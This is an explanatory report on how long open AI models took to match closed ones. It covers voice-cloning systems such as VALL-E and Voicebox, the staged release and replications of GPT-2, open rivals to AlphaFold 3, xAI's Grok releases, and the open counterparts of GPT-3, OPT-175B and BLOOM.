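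Jemine did not have the means to organise a listening test that could settle this. The thesis reports an equal error rate of 4.5% for the new encoder, and Jemine was astonished that Google's figure for the same data was 10.14%. But the two figures are not comparable, because Jemine tested how well the encoder recognised real people, while Google used a separate encoder to test how well its synthetic voices passed for their targets. The 4.5% is good evidence that Jemine's encoder worked, but it does not show that the clones were better than Google's.

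In the thesis, Jemine called the cloning "reasonably good" but not as good as methods that use longer recordings. An early prototype could clone most voices but not some uncommon ones, and its sound contained noise and other flaws. The later synthesizer still paused in odd places, partly because the LibriSpeech transcripts have no punctuation.

The reproduction was nevertheless popular, and by October 2024 more than 52,000 GitHub users had starred it. By then, its instructions included a note that many commercial services sounded better and pointers to newer open projects, including Coqui TTS and MetaVoice-1B.

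The lag was therefore one year for a system that did the same job in the same way, and longer for one of equal quality. YourTTS, an open model described in 2021, allows a rough estimate of the longer lag. In a later Microsoft test on LibriSpeech speakers, its similarity score was 1.05 points below that of real recordings. Google's system had scored 1.30 points below real recordings in Google's own test. These figures suggest that YourTTS was at least about as good, but they do not prove that it was better, because the listeners and sentences were different. If its weights came out with the paper, open models took at most about three and a half years to reach Google's 2018 level, and another open model may have got there sooner.

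### VALL-E: a closed model overtakes an open one

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced VALL-E, reports the Microsoft test. It calls YourTTS the state of the art and uses that model's public weights for the comparison. At the start of 2023, open models were therefore level with closed ones or ahead of them in this kind of cloning, at least among systems described in papers. Companies may have had better private systems.

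VALL-E needs only three seconds of speech to clone a voice. It predicts each unit of sound from the ones before it, as a language model such as GPT-3 predicts words. The units come from EnCodec, a ready-made neural network for compressing audio. EnCodec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each with 1,024 possible values. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error.

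To clone a voice, the user supplies the three-second recording, its transcript and the new text. One network generates the first code of every frame, in order, as a continuation of the recorded speech. A second network then fills in the other seven codes one at a time, each for all the frames at once. EnCodec turns the codes back into sound. VALL-E works from the recording itself rather than using a separate speaker encoder to reduce the voice to one short list of numbers, so it also copies the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room.

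The approach depends on a lot of data. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 readers, and used speech-recognition software to write the transcripts. Earlier systems had typically learned from a few hundred hours at most. The results on LibriSpeech were:

| | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, rated by listeners (1–5) | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
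| Similarity, measured by software (−1 to 1) | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| Words that speech-recognition software got wrong | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

In listeners' ratings of similarity, VALL-E closed almost 90% of the gap between YourTTS and real recordings. The test was small, with 40 sentences and six raters, but the margin of error was only about 0.1 points. When software measured similarity, VALL-E closed only a little over half of the gap.

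VALL-E's lead was much smaller on VCTK, where listeners gave it 3.81 for similarity, YourTTS 3.70 and real recordings 4.29. YourTTS had an advantage there because its training data included 49 of the 60 speakers. VALL-E also had trouble with accents, which are rare in the audiobooks it was trained on, and it sometimes skipped or repeated words.

Outsiders could get most of what they needed to rebuild VALL-E. The audiobook collection and EnCodec were public, so outsiders did not face the problem that Jemine had with Google's private recordings. The training ran on 16 graphics processors, half as many as Google had used for Tacotron 2's vocoder.

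### What Microsoft and Meta kept back

Wang and colleagues warned that VALL-E could help people impersonate a speaker or fool a bank's voice check, and suggested building software to detect its output. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) were more explicit about access in *VALL-E 2*, describing the next version as purely a research project that Microsoft had no plans to put into a product or make more widely available to the public. They named the same two risks and said that any real-world version should include a way to check that speakers had approved the use of their voices.

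VALL-E 2 is more reliable and faster than the original. VALL-E chose each code at random according to the predicted probabilities, which occasionally produced garbled speech. Choosing only among the most likely codes is safer, but can make the program repeat the same sound endlessly. VALL-E 2 checks the codes it has just produced for repetition and switches between the two methods accordingly. Its speed comes from generating the codes for several frames in one step.

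Chen and colleagues announced that VALL-E 2 was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that it scored higher than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity on LibriSpeech and VCTK. A clone could do this and still not fool a family member. Some of the real recordings are noisy, and a person sounds slightly different from one recording to the next, so a clone that sticks closely to its sample can score higher than the actual speaker. The result also makes these tests less useful for measuring any later lag, because they hardly separate systems that all score as well as real speech.

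Meta announced its own cloning model, Voicebox, in June 2023, five months after VALL-E. It kept the model and code private, citing the risk of misuse. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained the model to restore a missing part of a recording from the transcript and the sound on either side. To clone a voice, the model uses a sample of it as the surrounding sound and generates the new sentence as the missing part.

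Voicebox fills the gap with a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a piece of real speech x₁ (as a spectrogram) and an equal amount of random noise x₀, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to speech, and its direction is always x₁ − x₀. (The published formula also leaves a tiny amount of noise at the end.) The network takes the mixture, the text and the surrounding sound as input and learns to predict that direction. To generate speech, the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a short way in the predicted direction. Fewer than ten steps can be enough, and Voicebox was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E.

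Voicebox was also more accurate than VALL-E. Speech-recognition software got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong, compared with 5.9% of VALL-E's, and the software score for similarity to the original voice rose from 0.580 to 0.681. Voicebox's error rate was even lower than the 2.2% that Wang and colleagues had measured for real recordings, probably because it speaks more clearly than some of the people recorded.

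Voicebox could also use a voice recorded in one language to speak another, across six languages. The best earlier system for this was again YourTTS, which was open. Voicebox cut the average share of wrong words from 10.9% to 5.2% and raised voice similarity from 0.335 to 0.481.

Le and colleagues based their measurements on publicly available models, so an outside developer can measure an open model the same way and compare the result with Meta's published figures.

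### Paid access, open rivals and a withdrawal

Other companies offered voice cloning without releasing the weights. ElevenLabs sold it to the public as an online service. In 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second sample, but let only a small group of partners use it because of the risk of misuse.

People who objected to these limits could use open models instead. Tortoise, which the programmer James Betker built alone, was available to download before Microsoft announced VALL-E. Like YourTTS, it was an open cloning system that preceded the famous closed ones. The start-up Coqui based its XTTS model on Tortoise's design. OpenVoice separates the sound of a voice from its style, so users can control emotion and accent independently of the person they imitate. F5-TTS is the open model most similar to Voicebox, which Meta held back, because it uses the same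 gap-filling task and flow matching.

The licences for the XTTS and F5-TTS weights forbid commercial use.

In 2025, a year after ruling out wider access to VALL-E 2, Microsoft released a different, open model that could clone voices. This model, VibeVoice, generates long conversations between several speakers. Within weeks Microsoft disabled the code repository, saying that people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. It also removed the weights of the larger version, while those of a smaller version stayed online.

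But people had already copied the code and the larger model. The permissive licence let them share the copies, so both remained available from other accounts.

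## How long do developers wait before publishing a model they first held back?

Microsoft tried to withdraw a voice model that it had already published. Other developers have done the reverse, keeping a model closed at first and releasing its weights later. In four well-known cases this took between four and a half months and just over a year:

| Model | Announcement | Later release | Days | What outsiders received |
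|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Full weights, free to download |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | 3 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | 135 | Weights from before the chat training |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind) | 8 May 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 187 | Code, and weights for approved academics |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 13 August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | 375 | Weights, with limits on use |

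The developer's timing can matter less when others publish a similar model first. Two graduate students published a copy of GPT-2 about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original, and a start-up published a rival to AlphaFold 3 two months before DeepMind shared its weights.

### GPT-2 in four instalments

GPT-2 is a language model that can continue a text, word by word, for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and made four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a technical paper and the smallest version, which is about 8% of the size of the largest. It held back the larger versions, the training code and the training data.

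OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam. The larger versions seemed more dangerous because they wrote coherent text more reliably. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at NVIDIA, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described and called the decision the "opposite of open".

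In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted staged release and published the second version, according to MIT Technology Review. In August, it published the third and said the full model would probably follow within a few months, unless misuse of the third version or research by OpenAI's partners changed the plan. The full model came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

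The nine months therefore resulted from several decisions, and OpenAI had not set that period in advance. There is no standard length to compare it with. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 and later surveyed release methods, wrote that substantial research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or years.

OpenAI gave four research organisations earlier access to the larger versions. Its standard agreement prohibited them from passing the model on or using it commercially. They also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), notes that every additional partner also made a leak or a hack more likely.

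### What OpenAI observed

One of the partners, a team at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by three of the versions:

| Weights | Release | Days after announcement | Credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | 0 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | About 80 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 187 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 264 | 6.91 |

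The largest version scored only 0.19 points higher than the one before it, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to publish. But the increase over the version released in May was 0.84 points, more than four times as much. Releasing a model in steps makes each step look small, even if the total change is large.

The survey also showed why the scores were so close. People often noticed mistakes in a story and explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Larger versions made fewer factual errors, but accuracy affected the ratings less than believability did.

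A second partner, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether extremists could adapt the model. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it learned to produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI monitored websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns to find out whether such misuse was happening.

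Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse on public forums. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to have little technical skill. The team thought most of their interest probably came from press coverage of OpenAI's announcement, so the warning about GPT-2 may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

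This is weak evidence about skilled attackers. The team acknowledged that criminal groups and governments would be hard to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It also could not observe how people would use the full model until it was public. The absence of visible misuse was a reason to think that amateurs posed less of an immediate threat than OpenAI had feared, and the report used it that way.

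After the nine months, OpenAI still had no reliable way to recognise GPT-2's output. Its best detector was right about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a practical system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The requirement is so high because people write most of the text online. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector misclassified 5% of both the machine-written and human-written ones, it would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so more than five out of six flagged posts would be human-written.

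By November, other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI acknowledged in its final report that, because it had described the method and published smaller versions, "security through obscurity" was no longer workable and people with enough motivation could rebuild the model.

### Copies of GPT-2

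By 20 August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size version. Some groups were holding back on purpose. Hugging Face kept a large model private, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first released only the smaller versions of Grover, a similar model for writing news. The lag that summer therefore depended on restraint as well as technical difficulty.

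"Replicated" can also mean less than it seems to. In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a model with 1.5 billion weights and planned to publish it. Leahy had followed the published description as closely as possible and trained the model for about a week on Google's specialised AI chips, using a system more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy then tested it properly with OpenAI's help.

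The tests measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the words that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* gives these results:

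| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of story passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model was the same size as OpenAI's but far worse, and Leahy doubted that it wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest version. Small differences in the training set-up caused the gap. Leahy's first evaluation did not reveal the problem, partly because the training data included some of the test text. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's count of more than five replications, which came without scores.

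Leahy decided not to release the model after talking to other researchers. Leahy argued that it could still have helped someone build a better one with less computing time, and that publishing it would have undermined the case for caution.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, instead published their copy of GPT-2, OpenGPT-2, in August 2019. OpenAI had said on 20 August that no full-size model was public, so the copy came out between then and 31 August, a lag of 187 to 198 days. OpenAI released its own full-size model 66 to 77 days later.

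In *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Sagar describes how Gokaslan and Cohen recreated GPT-2. They started with Grover's code and changed its training task to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its training data but had explained that it collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. Gokaslan and Cohen took links from a public archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text of the pages, and removed very short documents and those not in English.

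Training the students' copy used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free through its academic programme. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, later estimated that the original GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000. The copy was therefore no cheaper, but people without a large laboratory's budget could afford it.

Gokaslan and Cohen reported that OpenGPT-2's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried, and Solaiman and colleagues also called the two models similar. OpenGPT-2 therefore matches GPT-2 much more closely than Leahy's model does, though nobody ran the Cornell credibility survey on it.

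They gave two main reasons for publishing it. The first was that other groups could do the same, so keeping one copy private would not protect anyone for long. The second was that large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so researchers working on defences needed access to one. OpenAI's results support the first reason better than the second. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a different kind of language model that was already public and cannot easily write text. This detector consistently outperformed those based on GPT-2 models of the same size.

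### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals

DeepMind held back AlphaFold 3 for commercial reasons. The model predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins together with the molecules attached to them, such as DNA or a drug. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, was using it in its own work. When the two companies described the model in the journal Nature in May 2024, they published neither the code nor the weights.

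Outside scientists could use only a web server, which did not let them predict how a protein would interact with a potential drug, according to IndiaAI. They therefore could not check some of the paper's most valuable results. Many protested that this made the work impossible to reproduce, and DeepMind quickly promised an open version within six months, according to a Nature report excerpted by Human Progress.

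Isomorphic Labs announced the release of the code and weights on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics who applied could get the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, wrote on a scientific mailing list that approval took two or three days. This was a gated release, so the 187 days measure how long university researchers waited. Drug companies, which compete with Isomorphic Labs, still could not use the weights.

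Other groups had begun building their own versions of AlphaFold3 within a month of the paper, according to *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* in Nature (Callaway, 2024). They had the published method, and the protein structures needed for training were in public databases.

The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September 2024, 124 days after the AlphaFold 3 paper and 63 days before DeepMind's own release. On PoseBusters, a test of how accurately a program places a small molecule in a protein, Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76%. The test has about 430 cases, so the difference is roughly four molecules, too few to show which model is better. The results are close enough to call Chai-1 an independent match for AlphaFold 3 on this task, the one that DeepMind's server had restricted.

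Chai-1's downloadable version was at first limited to non-commercial use, though companies could use the model on the start-up's website. Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under a licence that permits commercial use, and they also published the training code. In their tests, Boltz-1 performed about as well as AlphaFold 3. A drug company that wanted to run such a model on its own computers and keep its research secret waited about half a year for a rival to AlphaFold 3.

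Companies had a strong interest in developing open rivals to AlphaFold 3. In October 2025, five of them joined a project to train one such rival, OpenFold3, on their confidential data without revealing the data to one another, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. DeepMind's terms would not have allowed them to do this with AlphaFold 3.

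### Grok and the release of older models

Elon Musk's company xAI has released models once it no longer relied on them as its best product. It announced its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and published the weights of the underlying model, Grok-1, 135 days later. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks before the release, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitment to openness. xAI announced the successor, Grok-1.5, eleven days after the release.

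A release of the same model can still be incomplete, as with Grok-1. xAI published the version from the end of the first stage of training, before the further training that taught it to hold a conversation. Anyone could download it, and the licence allowed commercial use, but it did not behave like the chatbot customers had been using. At 314 billion weights, it was also far too large for an ordinary computer.

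The next release took much longer. On 23 August 2025, Musk announced that "Grok 2.5", xAI's best model of the previous year, was open. The files are named Grok 2, a model xAI had launched 375 days earlier. By then xAI had also launched Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 2's licence prohibits using it to train other AI models.

In the same announcement, Musk promised to publish Grok 3 in about six months, around February 2026. Grok 3 had launched in February 2025, so the wait would again be about a year.

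### OpenAI after GPT-2

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. It had trained these models for open release, so they had no waiting time like GPT-2's. OpenAI reported that the larger one nearly equalled o4-mini, a closed model it had launched 111 days earlier, on the main reasoning tests. OpenAI kept the weights of o4-mini private, so the 111 days measure how soon it chose to offer similar abilities in a separate, open model.

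The same is true of GPT-3. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and offered it through an API, but more than six years later it still has not published the weights. Other developers have had to train every downloadable model of that kind.

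## When did a model as good as GPT-3 become downloadable?

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In May 2022, about 23 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, Meta released an approximate copy called OPT-175B, but gave its weights only to researchers it approved. BLOOM, a model of similar size and roughly similar quality, became free for anyone to download in July 2022, about 25 months after the paper. Both models probably scored slightly below the original GPT-3, and by then OpenAI was offering its customers improved versions.

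### When to start the clock

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 became famous for the ability described in the title. Given a few worked examples of a task and a new question, the model could often continue the pattern correctly without further training. OpenAI trained eight versions, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). "GPT-3" usually means the largest.

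The model existed well before the paper. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3's spread, estimates that OpenAI could have published four months earlier. The estimate is a subtraction:

delay = time from the end of training to publication − time needed to test the model and write the paper

Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3's training ended in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that testing and writing took three of those months. An OpenAI employee later told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had deliberately delayed the paper for months, partly out of concern about speeding up the development of more powerful AI.

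Outsiders could first apply to use GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced a private test of its API. OpenAI reviewed each customer's app before it could go live. The company said it was not releasing the weights because it wanted income to pay for its research and the power to cut off customers who misused the model. It also argued that few organisations apart from large companies could afford to run such big models themselves, so an API would help small businesses more.

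The API did more than the paper to make GPT-3 widely known. Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their peak until 11 July 2020, then peaked in the week of 19 July, as early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API. That month it agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

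GPT-3's paper and API came out 14 days apart, so the lag is nearly the same counted from either. Counting from the end of training adds about seven months, but rivals could not copy a model they had not heard of, so the paper's date is better for measuring how long they took to respond.

### Gopher and other closed rivals

DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020. Rethink Priorities puts this seven months after GPT-3, counting from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. That is a useful measure of how soon another laboratory had a better model after learning about GPT-3, but it compares different stages of the two projects. DeepMind was about 14 months behind if both models are dated by the end of training, and just over 18 months behind if both are dated by their papers, since it did not describe Gopher publicly until December 2021.

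DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, said that it had begun building larger language models before the GPT-3 paper came out, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push internally.

Gopher has 280 billion weights. In DeepMind's tests, it beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those compared. DeepMind published these results 12 months after training ended. If three months would have been enough for testing and writing, as Cottier assumed for GPT-3, the delay was nine months. DeepMind did not release the weights, training code or data. Irving said the aim was to limit the spread of things that could cause harm.

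Several other companies built models on GPT-3's scale long before the public could download one. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperClova, a Korean-language model with 204 billion weights, in May 2021. In August 2021 the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs introduced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, with 178 billion, and offered it through an API. Google described PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022. Rethink Priorities counts nine "GPT-3-like" models that preceded OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. To qualify, a model had to predict text and have used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. These criteria are only a rough guide to quality, since a developer can waste computation, and some of the nine worked mainly in Korean or Chinese.

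### The first open attempts

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, set out to build an open GPT-3. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release a weak copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI published a series of steadily larger models, but none approached the size of GPT-3. Larger models followed from other developers in 2022:

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights | Who could download it |
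|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | Up to 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion | Approved applicants |

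EleutherAI's first models were close in size to the smaller GPT-3 versions with 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion weights, and its licences allowed commercial use. By mid-2021, people could download models of this size, but nothing nearly as large as the full GPT-3, which had attracted most of the attention.

GPT-NeoX-20B was the most serious attempt. Two people did most of the work, and the cloud-computing company CoreWeave provided the chips for free. The team did not have the resources to search for good training settings, so it based its settings on those in OpenAI's paper.

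A standard approximation shows how far the project fell short of GPT-3's scale. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations. For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³. EleutherAI used an estimated 9.3 × 10²² for GPT-NeoX-20B, around 30% as much. The result was the largest model of its type that anyone could download at the time, but it performed worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, who contributed most to it, later put the chance that the team could have matched GPT-3 with enough chips at 40–50%.

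### How Meta copied GPT-3

Meta had far more computing power, and it aimed for GPT-3's full size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, took most of their design from OpenAI's paper, both to make it easier for others to understand and to reduce the risk of a failed training run. The published settings of the two largest models are very similar:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
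| Attention heads in each layer | 96 | 96 |
| Width (numbers that represent each token) | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Tokens per training step | 3.2 million | 2 million |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |

An attention head is a part of a layer that draws information from earlier words in the text. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the weights. The number of layers and the width almost fix the size of the model, because a network of this type has about

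12 × layers × width²

weights. For both models, that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion. A developer who copies those two settings therefore gets a model of the same size, but its quality also depends on the training text and on how well the training goes.

Meta did not have OpenAI's training text, so it assembled its own from public sources, including books, news stories, Reddit discussions and parts of the Pile, a large collection of text published by EleutherAI. After the team removed duplicates, about 180 billion tokens remained. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so Meta must have used much of the text more than once.

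The training was also interrupted often, which the table doesn't show. Meta published a logbook of the run along with its code, and the paper summarises the main problems. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically. For each manual restart, engineers ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them, and continued from the last saved copy of the model.

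Sometimes the machines worked but the training went wrong. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, would start to climb instead of falling. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier copy of the model and continuing with a lower learning rate. Meta improvised these changes during training, so no one could have copied them from OpenAI's paper. The team also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and it switched back.

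These interruptions took a lot of time. Meta used 992 chips, each of which reached up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 3.15 × 10²³ operations would take 25 days without a break. Meta took an estimated 78 days to get from the start of the project to a finished model, then spent about four more months on evaluation and publication. If GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, Meta's copy was ready about 27 months later, in early 2022.

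### Who could get the weights

Meta let anyone download its smaller OPT models, which had up to 66 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access to OPT-175B. Those at universities, government bodies, civil society organisations and industrial laboratories were eligible, and Meta asked applicants about their intended use and previous publications. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

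Zhang and colleagues said they wanted researchers to study the risks of such models before companies used them widely. They also hoped to spare other groups the cost and carbon emissions of training another such model. They considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", but OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3 for nearly two years.

In its summary, Rethink Priorities lists OPT-175B as "open-sourced" 23 months after GPT-3, but it notes in a footnote that downloading the model required approval. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain the weights. The 23 months therefore measure the wait for an approved researcher. A start-up that wanted to build a product, or a hobbyist with no publications, still had no access to the weights. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, later offered an API for OPT-175B.

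### Was OPT-175B as good as GPT-3?

Zhang and colleagues at Meta described OPT-175B as "comparable to GPT-3". They tested it on 16 standard language tasks, such as choosing the most sensible ending to a story or answering school science questions, and compared the results with the scores in OpenAI's paper. When the prompt contained no examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, the scores of both companies' models rose and fell unpredictably as the models got larger. At least one of these tasks had only 56 test questions, so a single answer changed the score by almost two percentage points.

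The paper is less consistent about prompts that include examples. According to the text, the average scores are similar, but according to the chart's caption, OPT "lags behind" GPT-3. OpenAI advertised learning from a few examples in the title of its GPT-3 paper, so this inconsistency significantly weakens the claim that the models are equal.

The averages also leave out two tasks. GPT-3 did better on MultiRC and OPT did better on WIC, so leaving them out doesn't obviously help either model.

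Rethink Priorities set a more explicit standard, defining a replication as a model with an identical architecture whose performance differs from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, so Cottier judged that it just qualified. But Cottier estimated that the true average shortfall was between 1 and 5 percentage points, and most of that range is above the limit. Cottier also acknowledged that the 2% threshold was somewhat arbitrary and partly reflected Meta's description of the models as comparable.

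An average can also hide large differences. A model that is 2 points worse than GPT-3 on all 14 benchmarks has the same average as one that ties GPT-3 on 13 and is 28 points worse on the last. A user who cares about that task would not consider the second model a match for GPT-3.

Another problem with comparing Meta's scores to OpenAI's is that Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's published MultiRC score for GPT-3 when they ran OpenAI's API model through their own test software. At least some of the apparent difference between the models on that task may therefore come from how each company tested them. The same could be true of smaller differences on other tasks, whichever model scored higher.

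Meta avoided this problem in a second set of tests by running both models itself. It used Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API:

| Test | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech, no examples (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting hate speech, one example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples, yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples, three possible answers | 0.672 | 0.812 |
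| Preference for stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs (lower is better) | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Language ability and lack of bias, StereoSet (higher is better) | 60.8 | 60.0 |

OPT was better than Davinci at recognising hate speech, though Davinci's score dropped sharply when it was given several examples, which suggests that the test's format may have suited it badly. OPT showed slightly more bias on CrowS-Pairs and about the same amount on StereoSet. It also produced toxic language more often when continuing short pieces of text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit discussions in OPT's training data explained both its skill at detecting abuse and its tendency to produce it.

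These tests ran both models with the same software, but Davinci may no longer have been the model in OpenAI's 2020 paper. Zhang and colleagues thought the API might include safety controls that the original lacked, and OpenAI had said when it launched the service that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology. So neither comparison gave the original GPT-3 and OPT exactly the same test. Together, the comparisons suggest that OPT was close to GPT-3 on standard tasks and probably a little worse. Some AI researchers who discussed OPT at the time thought it was notably worse at useful work, but they gave no measurements.

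### Which GPT-3 had Meta matched?

OPT-175B resembled the GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2020. By early 2022, OpenAI was also offering versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, called InstructGPT, through its API.

The original GPT-3 learned only to continue text, so a user had to write a prompt whose natural continuation was the desired answer. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further with human feedback, so that users could ask directly for what they wanted. OPT had no such training. Zhang and colleagues reported that it handled direct questions and instructions poorly, and often wrote an imaginary dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also tended to repeat itself and get stuck in loops.

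A researcher studying how large language models work could use OPT much as they would have used the 2020 model. A company choosing between the two services in May 2022 would have found OpenAI's clearly more convenient than running OPT, even if Meta's licence had allowed it to use OPT in a product. The 23 months therefore measure how long it took to match the 2020 version of GPT-3, not the version OpenAI was offering by then.

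### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first freely downloadable model close to GPT-3 in both size and measured quality. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the project that built it. The AI company Hugging Face started the project, and French state research agencies provided the computing power. Anyone could download the weights, which took up 329 gigabytes. The licence permitted commercial use but prohibited specific harmful uses.

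The Russian company Yandex had released YaLM, a model with 100 billion weights, in June. Counting it instead of BLOOM would shorten the lag by a few weeks. But YaLM was much smaller than GPT-3, and Cottier guessed that it did not perform comparably.

BLOOM differed from OPT because BigScience wanted it to work in many languages. Only about 30% of its training text was English, compared with 93% of GPT-3's. BLOOM was at best an independent match for GPT-3 rather than a replication.

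The evidence that BLOOM matched GPT-3 is indirect. On the tasks that BigScience used to test both BLOOM and OPT-175B, each model averaged about 47%. Since OPT scored about 2 points below GPT-3 in Meta's tests, BLOOM was probably about 2 points below GPT-3 too. But the two comparisons used different tasks, so the plausible range for BLOOM's shortfall is 1 to 10 points, which is wider than for OPT's. English benchmarks also reveal little about BLOOM's performance in other languages, where it may have been more useful than GPT-3.

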